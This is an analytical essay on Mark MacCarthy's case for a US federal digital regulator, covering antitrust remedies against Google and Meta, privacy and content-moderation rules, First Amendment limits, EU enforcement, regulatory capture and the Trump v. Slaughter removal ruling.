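# Mark MacCarthy's case for a digital regulator and sector-by-sector AI rules

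## Why MacCarthy thinks antitrust courts and general agencies are not enough

Mark MacCarthy is an American scholar of technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and at Georgetown University. He wants Congress to create a single federal digital regulator with power over competition, privacy and content moderation (the decisions online services make about what users may post) in a handful of online industries. The United States has no such agency. The federal government mostly deals with companies such as Google and Meta by suing them under antitrust law for illegally gaining or keeping a monopoly, and by using the general powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against unfair and deceptive business practices. MacCarthy (2023) argued in *Regulating Digital Industries* that this is not enough. For artificial intelligence, he first asked existing agencies to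 police its use in their own fields, and by 2026 he also wanted licences for the most capable models.

MacCarthy has worked in both government and industry. His Brookings staff biography, *Mark MacCarthy*, lists degrees in economics and philosophy, a post as an analyst at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and a job handling telecommunications for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He worked there for the Michigan Democrat John Dingell during the breakup of the telephone company AT&T. He then moved to industry, where he headed the Washington office of the broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC, became a senior vice president at Visa, and ran public policy for the Software and Information Industry Association. *An Optimist’s Guide to Reining In Big Tech*, a review of his book in Just Security, reports that by his own account he worked in those years to resist various forms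 of government oversight.

### Five named industries

MacCarthy finds the phrase "big tech" too vague, so he lists five core digital industries: search, social media, e-commerce marketplaces, mobile app infrastructure (chiefly the app stores and phone software of Apple and Google) and advertising technology (the systems that auction space on web pages to advertisers). At the book's launch, recorded in Brookings' *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023), he said he chose them because problems of competition, privacy and content moderation are most visible there, and because people need these services to participate fully in economic, social and political life. A short list also keeps the agency specialised. His model is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which covers broadcasting, cable, satellite and telephone companies.

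In Brookings' *To regulate digital platforms, focus on specific business sectors* (2019), MacCarthy argued against using a general definition of a platform to decide which companies an agency regulates. Economists define a platform as a business that links two groups of customers and becomes more valuable to one group as the other grows. MacCarthy pointed out that this describes card payment systems, newspapers, taxi companies, property listings and services that send prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies, so an agency covering them all would be a second FTC. A company could also escape the definition by changing how it does business. For instance, an online marketplace that started buying goods and reselling them might no longer count as a platform.

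MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, wanted Congress to list in the statute the industries the agency would regulate. A drawback is that a new kind of service could stay outside the agency's reach until Congress amended the law.

### Why a court order does not finish the job

MacCarthy starts from network effects, which occur when each extra user makes a service more useful to the others. People join the social network where their friends already are. Shoppers go to the marketplace with the most merchants, and merchants go where the shoppers are. MacCarthy concedes that users like having one supplier. But a newcomer with few users has little to offer anyone, so he does not expect such markets to become competitive on their own.

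Antitrust law is poorly suited to this situation because it punishes companies for how they won or defended a monopoly, and a company that grew large through network effects alone may have broken no law. Even if the government proves misconduct and a judge splits the company up, the network effects remain, and users may gradually return to a single supplier. Someone has to keep watching the market after the judgment and adjust the rules as companies find ways around them. MacCarthy thinks a specialised agency would do this better than a court. It could make rules in advance for a whole industry, for example on interoperability (letting users of one service exchange messages or data with users of another), without first proving that one firm broke the law.

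Part of MacCarthy's case does not depend on monopoly. He quotes the antitrust economist Carl Shapiro, who warned that unregulated competition might set off "a race to the bottom" on privacy and on information disorder, the term MacCarthy uses for hate speech, disinformation and other harmful material online. If Shapiro is right, the government could win every antitrust case it brought without reducing either problem.

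MacCarthy thinks general agencies fall short for a different reason. At the launch, he said the FTC is a law enforcement agency that covers nearly the whole economy. It sues over past conduct and doesn't specialize in any one industry, while the work he has in mind requires long experience of writing and applying binding rules. He would still accept giving the job to the FTC at first. His historical example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, the old railway regulator, which gained authority over telephone rates in 1910. By his account, it left that power unused for 20 years, until Congress transferred it to the new FCC. The example illustrates his worry that an agency with a large main task will neglect a side task, though one case doesn't prove that agencies generally do this.

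### The AT&T breakup

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, once held the opposite view. She favoured breaking up some technology companies under a simple prohibition, after which the market would discipline itself. "When you've just got a bright-line rule, you don't need the regulators," she said, in a remark MacCarthy quotes in the book. He calls this "a triumph of hope over experience", referring to the experience with AT&T.

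Before its breakup, AT&T provided very good standard telephone service. According to AEI's *The US Approach to Antitrust Policy in Technology Markets* (2022), it ran into trouble with the antitrust authorities because it dominated both equipment and local service, which left customers with only the option that suited AT&T. The settlement that took effect in 1984 separated the long-distance business from a set of regional companies, each with a local monopoly.

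The settlement needed continued supervision. Harold Greene, the federal judge in charge of it, spent a dozen years enforcing its restrictions on the regional companies to keep them from rebuilding the old monopoly. The Justice Department, the FCC and the utility commissions of the 50 states helped him. Congress then passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which gave the FCC the task of bringing competition into every part of the industry.

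MacCarthy told the launch audience that competition "didn't work all that successfully in the telecom area", but he maintained that it would have been impossible without a regulator.

The AT&T case shows that breaking up a network industry took continued oversight, which is enough to answer Warren's remark. It is weaker evidence that a specialised agency makes the difference. The FCC had existed for half a century by 1984, and AT&T had kept its monopoly while the agency regulated it. A judge, the Justice Department and more than 50 regulators were involved after the breakup, yet the results still disappointed one of the people who had worked on it. A digital regulator might therefore be necessary for competition in search or social media but still fail to produce it.

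### What the courts did with Google and Meta

Since the book came out, federal judges have decided three large cases in MacCarthy's core digital industries.

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google was a monopolist. Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* describes a first opinion on remedies in September 2025, a dispute over what it meant, and a final judgment on December 5, 2025. Mehta refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google may still pay phone makers and browser companies to feature its search engine, according to Digiday, but not on terms that enforce exclusivity. It must also give qualified rivals some of its search index and user data. The judgment lasts six years.

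Mehta also set up a technical committee of five experts to help the plaintiffs and the court enforce the judgment. Its tasks include vetting rivals that want the data, setting safeguards for it and reviewing Google's disclosures about its ad auctions. This is close to what a regulator's staff would do. The committee has been slow to start. A court filing by the Department of Justice (2026) shows that the parties were still reviewing the choice of the fourth and fifth members in May 2026, five months after the judgment. Google has since complained to the court that enforcers want measures beyond the order's intent, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

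The judgment may not last. In July 2026, enforcers asked the appeals court to undo the part that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google has also appealed, and the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9.

The second case concerned advertising technology. Google runs both a leading tool that publishers use to manage their ad space and the exchange, AdX, where that space is auctioned. A court found in 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two, and the Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order a sale, which she called "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight*). Google must instead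 let its publisher tool work with rival exchanges on the same terms as with AdX, share real-time auction data with competitors, and stop steering advertisers' bids towards its own products. An outside monitor and another technical committee will check compliance for six years, a term the court can extend. The plaintiffs had sought more than twice as long.

It is unclear how much a monitor can see. Justice Department lawyers had warned that Google could keep manipulating its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), and Google estimates that the exchange technology handles 55 million requests a second. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, adds that the plaintiffs presented evidence that Google invented a new tactic each time it dropped an old one,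 but Judge Brinkema gave that evidence little weight.

Some critics draw the same conclusion from this that Warren did. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that two judges found Google had broken the law and then let it keep its competitive weapons. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the European Commission held that only a sale would fix the same advertising conduct. In practice, though, a forced sale would have taken years, much of that time in appeals, and Vasant (2026), in *Google adtech monopoly decision prioritizes speed to bolster competition*, found that some of the businesses Google had harmed were not especially dismayed to get conduct rules sooner.

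Neither judge ordered a breakup, so the Google cases cannot show whether the parts of a divided Google would have recombined. They do support MacCarthy's claim about supervision. Both judges chose remedies that require years of monitoring, and each had to create a small supervisory body to do it. The courts managed this without a new agency, as a defender of antitrust could point out, but the bodies they created are narrow. Each covers one company and the markets in one lawsuit, and each ends when the judgment expires. Montoya notes that even within advertising, Brinkema exempted DV360, the Google buying tool that large advertisers use, from the orders on data sharing and interoperability.

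In the Meta case, by contrast, Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's suit in 2025 after a trial, ruling that Meta does not currently hold a monopoly. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC is asking an appeals court to reinstate the suit. Because the court found no violation, it imposed no order on Meta and appointed no monitor. MacCarthy could fairly argue that his proposed agency would fill this gap, since it could set rules for social media without first winning a monopoly case.

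But the Meta case also casts doubt on MacCarthy's premise that friends' presence on a social network pulls users towards a single supplier. Meta told the appeals court that posts by friends make up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If people now come mainly for material from strangers, they have less reason to stay where their friends are, and that pull is weaker than he supposed in 2023. *Antitrust Reform in the Digital Era*, a sceptical article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, warns that a digital regulator would give up the standards of evidence that antitrust courts impose. Boasberg applied those standards when he required the FTC to prove a present monopoly, which it could not do. MacCarthy's case for supervising social media now rests more on privacy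 and harmful content than on competition.

### Similar proposals and the bills in Congress

Before MacCarthy, Feld (2019) made an early book-length case for such an agency in *Case for the Digital Platform Act*. Harold Feld works at Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that has since gone well beyond MacCarthy's five industries. In *Digital Regulator*, the group asks for jurisdiction over "the entire digital landscape", including smaller companies. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, and two other former officials, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, proposed a Digital Platform Agency in a report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Their agency would promote competition and enforce a duty of care. MacCarthy said at the launch that all three had, like him, taken part in the effort to bring competition to telephones in the 1980s. Their agreement with him is therefore weaker evidence than it looks,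 since they all learned from the same case.

In the Senate, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced a bill for a federal commission on digital platforms in 2022 and reintroduced it in 2023 with Peter Welch of Vermont. By 2023 Warren had changed her mind about regulators, and that year she and the Republican Lindsey Graham proposed a digital regulator that would share enforcement with the FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

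## What the regulator would require on competition, privacy and content moderation

MacCarthy wants Congress to pass separate laws on competition, privacy and content moderation, and to let the digital regulator fill in the details through rulemaking. He borrows most of the duties from EU law. The Digital Markets Act covers competition on the largest platforms, the Digital Services Act covers harmful content and transparency, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data.

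### Competition

A company would have to let users take their data to another service (data portability) and make its service work with rival services (interoperability). It could not favour its own products over those of businesses that depend on its platform, for instance by listing its own brand above a merchant's better offer. The Digital Markets Act imposes similar duties. According to the review in Just Security, it also requires large platforms to give business users information about their customers, give advertisers tools to verify their ads, and let businesses link to offers elsewhere.

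At the Brookings book launch, MacCarthy compared these advance rules to the FCC's ownership rules for broadcasting, which limited what one owner could hold in a single city, across the country and in different kinds of media.

Limits on station ownership stop a company from becoming dominant through acquisitions, but a social network can become dominant through network effects without acquiring anyone. Interoperability addresses that problem more directly, but it is much harder to write into a rule than a cap on the number of stations. Christopher Lewis, the head of Public Knowledge, called it a "white whale" at the launch. He wanted an expert agency to work with the companies to study whether it could work. If it did, people could move to a service whose moderation they preferred and still talk to their friends.

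### Privacy

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for collecting or using personal data. In *What U.S. policymakers can learn from the European decision on personalized ads*, published by Brookings, MacCarthy urged Congress to adopt a modified version of this requirement. A company would have to show that it needs the data to provide its service, that the user has genuinely consented, or that it has a legitimate interest in using the data.

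He gave everyday examples in Brookings' *The European Data Protection Board goes after tech's personalized ad business model*. An online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, so it doesn't have to ask for consent. A shop that wants postcodes to learn about its customers must ask for consent, explain why it wants them, and still sell the goods to anyone who refuses. Fraud prevention could count as a legitimate interest, provided the company's need outweighs the customer's interest in privacy.

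American privacy laws tend to list permitted uses instead. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets credit bureaus use personal data for purposes such as lending, insurance and employment screening. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that a House committee approved in 2022 with bipartisan support, also used a list. MacCarthy objects that a fixed list goes out of date, and that the bill's list left out consent. He would keep a list for obvious cases and add the general standards. The statute could require a company claiming a legitimate interest to file a study with the regulator explaining why it needs the data, how the use would affect people and what safeguards it would add.

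A dispute over Meta's advertising shows how much would depend on the regulator. Meta claimed it had to use personal data for targeted ads to fulfil its contract with users. Ireland's privacy authority essentially agreed at first. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy authorities, overruled it, reasoning that Meta could sell ads based on location or language instead. In January 2023, the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million. Meta changed its legal basis to legitimate interest that April and later to consent, according to William Fry's *CJEU landmark data protection ruling for online and behavioural advertising*.

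MacCarthy foresaw that Meta might offer a paid version without targeted ads. A regulator would then have to judge whether the price was so high that users had no real choice. Meta later introduced such a subscription, as Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* records.

He also pointed out that the ruling covered only advertising. Meta could still use personal data to select and rank posts, and he doubted that it would collect any less. A legal-basis rule might therefore change how companies use data without much reducing the amount they hold. To go further, an American regulator would have to decide that some personalisation of the feed is unnecessary too. That would be harder to justify, since many people use social media for recommendations.

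### Content moderation

For content moderation, MacCarthy relies mainly on transparency. In Brookings' *Transparency is essential for effective social media regulation*, he proposed that companies tell users their content rules, explain why they remove posts, and provide a way to complain. Companies would also publish assessments of the risks their services create, such as the spread of hate speech or material harmful to teenagers. At the launch he added that they should set out how they plan to reduce those risks. They would also have to give qualified outside researchers access to internal data.

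The regulator would have to settle many practical details, such as whether companies report hate speech as a share of all posts or of all views. A few hateful posts with huge audiences would make up a small share of posts but a much larger share of views. To give researchers access to data, the regulator would have to vet applicants and decide whether journalists and campaign groups qualify. It would also have to choose between masking personal details and releasing identifiable data under contracts with penalties for misuse.

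MacCarthy thinks researcher access may be the most powerful of these tools. He cites a 2021 study in which Twitter found that its algorithms amplified conservative politicians and media more than others, contrary to conservative complaints of bias. Outside researchers with the same data could check whether Twitter was right.

Some critics find these requirements too weak. One government official told MacCarthy that regulators don't ask polluters to describe their pollution-control equipment, but set a limit on emissions and enforce it. MacCarthy agrees that social media companies, like polluters, harm others. But a limit on harmful speech could also suppress legitimate speech, and it would raise constitutional problems. He adds that nobody yet knows which remedies work, and that disclosure would supply the evidence for later rules.

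That is a sensible order of work, but it means the regulator would at first do little directly about information disorder. MacCarthy expects companies to clean up their services to avoid embarrassing reports. He supports this by analogy with financial reporting rules, which encourage good corporate conduct, but evidence from social media itself would be stronger.

### Where the three goals conflict

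MacCarthy wants one agency to handle all three areas because a rule that helps one can harm another. His example is a user who moves data to a rival service. The move helps competition, but the data includes information about the user's friends, who may not want the new company to have it. A separate competition regulator would tend to encourage the transfer and a privacy regulator to restrict it.

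Interoperability also makes moderation harder. A company can close the account of someone who harasses its users, but it has less control over messages from an account on another service. Privacy rules can get in the way too, because a company has to monitor what people post to find harmful material. Encryption is the hardest case, because breaking it would help investigators find child abuse images, for example, but would expose everyone else's private messages.

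A single agency could compromise, perhaps by letting people move their own posts freely but requiring consent before they transfer a friend's contact details. Separate agencies could negotiate the same rule, as Britain's agencies try to do, though MacCarthy worries that they would work at cross-purposes. Even if one agency had the final decision, Congress would have to specify in the law how much privacy to sacrifice for competition or leave the agency a great deal of discretion.

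### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. When MacCarthy launched his book in November 2023, the Supreme Court was about to review laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. Florida's law barred companies from demoting posts by or about political candidates and from penalising news organisations for what they published. Texas's law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Both laws also required companies to explain removals to affected users.

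MacCarthy predicted that transparency duties would survive. He thought must-carry rules, which oblige a company to carry certain speakers, had a reasonable chance because the Court had upheld such rules for television in the *Turner* case. He also had some sympathy for their purpose, and asked what would happen if Rupert Murdoch gained control of Facebook and ran it like Fox News. But he thought the Texas law was unconstitutionally vague because it was unclear what counted as a political viewpoint or how a company could deal with hate speech under such a rule.

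In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court decisions on both laws and sent the cases back. The lower courts had concentrated on services like Facebook's News Feed without asking how the laws would affect direct messages, email or online marketplaces. To guide them, the majority wrote that a company selecting and ranking posts for its main feed is engaging in protected expression, much like a newspaper editor. Texas could not override those choices to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives.

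MacCarthy was right that the Texas law was vulnerable, at least for main feeds, but wrong about why. The Court objected to the state's goal of rebalancing private speech and did not rely on vagueness. Must-carry rules fared worse than he had hoped. The majority cited the rules in *Turner* as an example of interference with editorial discretion. It did not rule specifically on Florida's protections for candidates and news organisations, so a narrow rule with a different purpose might still survive. But MacCarthy's worry about Murdoch is largely about political balance, and the Court held that a state may not regulate speech for that purpose.

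His prediction about transparency is harder to judge. He said at the launch that lower courts had largely approved such requirements, but they had split over the duty to explain removals. The appeals court in the Florida case thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome, while the court in the Texas case thought companies could expand the complaints systems they already had. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2023) argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that Florida's version was unconstitutional and Texas's was not. Florida required a "thorough rationale" within seven days, while Texas required a reason and a decision on any appeal within 14 days.

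In *Moody*, the Court told judges to ask whether the required explanations "unduly burden expression", a test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about advertising by lawyers. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* concluded that this test left ample room for transparency rules, and an analysis in Just Security also described the standard as more deferential. In *Online speech showdown*, Brennan, Thompson and Veitch thought the Court had left the matter unresolved.

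Two months later, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the question in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The case concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and drug distribution. They also had to give figures on the posts they had flagged and acted on in those categories. A trial judge had accepted the reports under the *Zauderer* test, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the reports forced companies into non-commercial speech about particular kinds of content, so the law had to meet the much tougher test of strict scrutiny. The court found that the law would probably fail that test because it required more than the state's goal of transparency justified.

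California gave up the contested provisions in a February 2025 settlement. Its attorney general agreed that they violated the First Amendment, according to Tech Policy Press, and AEI's *California Finally Abandons Facets of Flawed Social-Media Mandate* (2025) reports that the parties also agreed to a permanent injunction. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* (2025), Goldman called the rest of the law "basically a smoldering wreck". He doubted that the remaining disclosures would help anyone, since corporate compliance teams would water them down.

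MacCarthy's forecast has held only in part. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a state may make companies disclose their terms and describe how they enforce them. The risk reports he wants are much more likely to be struck down, because the regulator would specify statistics on hate speech and disinformation, and the court blocked a similar requirement. Congress could require general reports without naming any categories, but those would be less useful for comparing how companies handle hate speech. Neither *Moody* nor the California ruling addressed researcher access.

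The law is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit covers only the western states, and its ruling came at a preliminary stage, so another appeals court could disagree. In *The Corporate Case for Platform Transparency*, Thompson (2026) still argues for a federal transparency law after *Moody*.

### What enforcement in Europe has produced

The Digital Services Act already requires much of what MacCarthy wants, including risk assessments, outside audits and data access for researchers. But the reviewer in Just Security warned in 2023 that both new European laws could "come to naught" because companies would propose their own ways to comply and regulators could only accept or reject them, which would produce endless paperwork. The reviewer also thought the regulators lacked the power to write their own rules.

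The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since shown that it can punish companies. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its store. On the same day, it fined Meta €200 million, finding that the choice between a paid subscription and personalised ads did not give users a proper alternative. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission had also adopted detailed rules on researcher access that July, so it had more power to make rules than the reviewer feared.

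The fines were small compared with the legal maximums of 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Markets Act and 6% under the Digital Services Act. Meta's fine was less than 0.2% of its 2024 revenue. The dispute also went much as the reviewer had predicted. Meta introduced its subscription in 2023, revised its offer in 2024 and was fined in 2025 for the earlier version. That December, the Commission acknowledged a further proposal from Meta to give EU users a version with less personalised ads from January 2026. Enforcement changed the service, but it took more than two years.

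Researchers still have trouble getting data. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) compares X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, which have restricted the software interfaces that outsiders use to request data. Its January 2026 version identifies "audit blind-spots" where outsiders cannot independently check how the companies moderate posts or how their algorithms amplify them. This is a serious warning for MacCarthy, who relies heavily on researcher access. European researchers have a legal right to data and a regulator that can fine companies for withholding it, yet they still can't see enough to check the companies' work. An American regulator would face the same resistance, and companies could also challenge its demands under the First Amendment.

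## How the agency would be built, and the objections to it

An American regulator's ability to overcome that resistance would depend on its powers and on who could dismiss its leaders. MacCarthy wanted a commission of five members, with no more than three from one party. The president would be able to remove a member only for cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out that protection, and its other recent decisions have made it harder for any agency to write and enforce rules.

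### The design

Congress would list the industries the agency covers. *Key functions of a digital regulatory agency* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes provisions for extending the list as technology and business models change, so that new kinds of service are covered too. The agency would write the detailed rules and have the final say when its three goals conflict.

MacCarthy wanted to protect the commissioners from dismissal mainly because their work would come close to regulating speech. Officials could abuse even a disclosure rule, for example by opening an inquiry into a company's reports on hate speech because they disliked the views the company allowed. *Transparency Recommendations for Regulatory Regimes of Digital Platforms* warns of "a significant risk of partisan abuse" for this reason, and asks for public accountability as well as independence. As another safeguard, MacCarthy relies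 on transparency rules, which would not let the agency decide which posts stay up.

At the Brookings book launch, Christopher Lewis of Public Knowledge suggested adding diversity and localism, two traditional goals of media regulation, to the agency's duties. MacCarthy agreed that Congress could add such duties later, and pointed out that the FCC already enforces equal employment rules in the communications industry.

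The Brookings book also has a section on co-regulation, in which companies help to write or run the rules and a public agency supervises them. *New Digital Realities* (2020), the Shorenstein Center report by Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman, proposes a version in which industry and the agency would draw up an enforceable code of conduct together, and the agency could act on its own if that failed. That power matters because companies know far more about their own systems than officials do. The review in Just Security criticised the European laws for letting companies propose how they would comply, and a weak code would have the same fault.

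To balance the companies' influence, MacCarthy would give public-interest groups, academics and technical experts a special role in the agency's decisions. He mentioned technical committees as one option but said he had no strong view on how to arrange this.

### Starting inside the FTC

MacCarthy would prefer a new agency from the start, but he doubts that Congress can agree on new duties and a new body to enforce them at the same time. He proposes that the FTC first set up a technology bureau, which Congress would turn into a separate agency some years later. Bills on competition, privacy and social media transparency had each named the FTC as enforcer, so by 2023 Congress was already moving towards a single digital regulator without having planned one.

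MacCarthy cited as a precedent the transfer of telephone regulation from the Interstate Commerce Commission to the FCC, which Congress created in 1934 to take on both that job and the work of the Federal Radio Commission. The transfer shows that Congress can move a duty to a specialised agency once the need is clear. But it took 24 years, and digital regulation placed temporarily at the FTC could stay there just as long. MacCarthy acknowledged that creating an agency from scratch is slow too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, took years to become fully effective.

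Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman, would keep the job at the FTC permanently. He said at the launch that the agency already has expertise in antitrust and privacy, and that online disinformation is a form of deception, which the FTC has policed for decades. His last point goes too far. The FTC can act against a company that lies about how it moderates posts, but most disinformation comes from users, and much of it has nothing to do with selling anything.

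MacCarthy replied that the FTC could not combine this specialised job with its general one. Public Knowledge agrees in its *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) that the FTC lacks the right experience. It also rejects expanding the FCC, which might favour the network companies it has traditionally regulated. MacCarthy's dispute with Leibowitz is narrow, though. Leibowitz said he would support Warren's new agency if he could wave a magic wand, and MacCarthy said he would be content with the FTC if it worked.

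Lawrence Spiwak objects to the whole idea of a digital regulator. *A poor case for a “digital platform agency”* (Spiwak, 2026) argues that advocates want one because they find antitrust cases too slow and too demanding of evidence. Spiwak adds that people often call the existing agencies ineffective or captured. If so, supporters have to explain why a new one would be better.

### Regulatory capture

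An industry captures its regulator when the agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler, who popularised the idea, wrote that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Leibowitz said at the launch that capture is more common at agencies that oversee one industry than at general ones.

In *Thank you, Stigler Center, for the Compliment. Now Here’s Why You’re Wrong* (2020), Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, thinks an agency that oversees many industries is harder for any one of them to dominate. He also thinks companies have less to gain from influencing an agency that mostly brings cases than one that mostly writes rules. By that reasoning, MacCarthy's regulator would be an attractive target, because it would cover only five industries and its main power would be to write rules.

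Some supporters of a digital regulator share the worry. A 2019 report from the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago recommended a "Digital Authority" but conceded that industry might capture it and use it to keep out new competitors. For that reason, the report's summary proposed starting the authority inside the FTC. Two economists involved in the report, Fiona Scott Morton and Luigi Zingales, suggested rotating staff among the FTC's consumer protection, antitrust and digital divisions to keep them from growing too close to technology companies. MacCarthy's second step, a separate agency, would remove this protection because its staff would have no other divisions to rotate through.

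Thomas Lambert (2021), a law professor at the University of Missouri, concluded that antitrust's slowness and vague standards probably do less harm than a permanent regulator would, because companies would lobby the regulator for favours and might capture it. Like Chilson, he argues from incentives. Neither measures how much more often companies capture specialised agencies, so it's hard to say how strong the objection is.

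MacCarthy thinks people overstate the risk of regulatory capture. If they believed that capture defeats the purpose of regulation, he said, they would want to abolish the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because of the drug companies' influence, and nobody proposes that. The example shows that people prefer an imperfect regulator to none, but not that the FDA has resisted capture. His other example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, is more useful. Congress separated consumer protection from the existing financial regulators partly to prevent capture, so creating a specialised agency can itself be a precaution against it.

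He would also bar former staff from working on issues they had handled at the agency, or perhaps on any matter before it. Commissioners might serve ten-year terms so that they would not treat the post as a step towards a job in industry. Leibowitz agreed that long terms help. But a broad ban on later work could make hiring difficult, because the agency would need engineers who understand advertising auctions and ranking algorithms, and many of them would expect to return to industry.

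MacCarthy's best reply is that companies could capture a digital bureau inside the FTC just as easily as a separate agency, which Leibowitz had partly conceded. Staff rotation might make the bureau somewhat harder to capture, but its staff would be less specialised, and specialisation is the main reason MacCarthy wants a new regulator.

### One authority or several

MacCarthy wants the regulator to have exclusive authority over its field. Leibowitz and Harleen Gambhir, who was counsel to Senator Warren, argued at the launch that other agencies should keep their powers in case the new one fails to act.

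Leibowitz had fought over this before, when Congress was designing the CFPB. The Treasury Department and Senator Chris Dodd wanted the CFPB to have exclusive authority over nonbank financial companies. The FTC objected that a later administration might not care about consumer protection, and the FTC kept its powers. Gambhir defended the shared enforcement in the Warren and Graham bill on the same grounds, though she acknowledged it would take more coordination.

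MacCarthy fears that agencies with overlapping powers would reach conflicting decisions and have no way to resolve them except to talk until they agreed. He points to Britain, where Ofcom supervises social media, the Information Commissioner's Office handles privacy, and the Competition and Markets Authority handles competition. The three discuss their work in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but each makes its own decisions. He gives no case in which they have issued contradictory rules, so the British example shows a risk more than a failure. According to the review in Just Security, he has some hope for Ofcom because Britain's Online Safety Act gives it extensive powers.

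Lewis largely agreed with MacCarthy. He said federal agencies with overlapping authority over radio spectrum had needed a formal memorandum on how to work together. But he thought the FCC and the antitrust enforcers had worked well side by side, with the FCC promoting competition through regulation and the enforcers bringing cases.

That division of labour suggests a compromise. The conflicts MacCarthy fears arise mostly when agencies write rules, while Leibowitz and Gambhir worry mostly about an agency that doesn't enforce them. Congress could let only the digital regulator write the rules and allow the FTC, the Justice Department and the states to sue companies that break them. They might interpret a rule differently, but a court could settle the disagreement.

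### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The legal basis for independent agencies came from a dispute at the FTC. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC did not use executive power because its work resembled that of a legislature when it made rules and that of a court when it decided cases. Congress could therefore protect commissioners from being fired without cause, and it later created many more agencies of this kind.

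At the launch in November 2023, Leibowitz and MacCarthy both thought the Court would probably overturn that decision. MacCarthy said losing it would be "a huge disaster" and would force him to rethink part of his design.

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will.

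A digital regulator would need most of the same powers, so its commissioners would have no job protection either. On the same day, the Court upheld it for governors of the Federal Reserve, but relied on the central bank's distinct history, which a new agency would lack.

The ruling does not affect the rest of the design. Congress can still create a bipartisan commission, list the industries it covers and give it rulemaking power. If the law also banned removing commissioners without cause, the courts would probably strike out that clause and keep the rest, as the Court has done in earlier cases.

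MacCarthy now takes a calmer view than he did in 2023. In *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided* (2026), he argues that the ruling changes little because presidents already choose each commission's chair, who sets its priorities. Under Ronald Reagan, the FCC's chairs weakened limits on media ownership and repealed the Fairness Doctrine, which had required balanced news coverage. Tom Wheeler, the chair under Barack Obama, imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers, which his successor under Trump repealed.

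These examples show that presidents could already set an agency's general direction. MacCarthy originally wanted independence to keep the White House out of specific decisions closely related to speech. He concedes that a president can now remove any commissioner inclined to vote the "wrong" way. He still prefers a commission, since a single administrator would have no more protection, and he thinks the need for a quorum would discourage mass firings. Other advocates, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026 Research Agenda*, treat the choice between a commission and a single director as an open question.

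Debevoise's *Supreme Court Clarifies Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) reports that the FTC has only two commissioners left, both Republicans. In 2023 Leibowitz had hoped that members of the other party would remain to dissent even if presidents gained the power to fire commissioners. The law limits how many seats one party may hold, but a president can leave the other seats empty.

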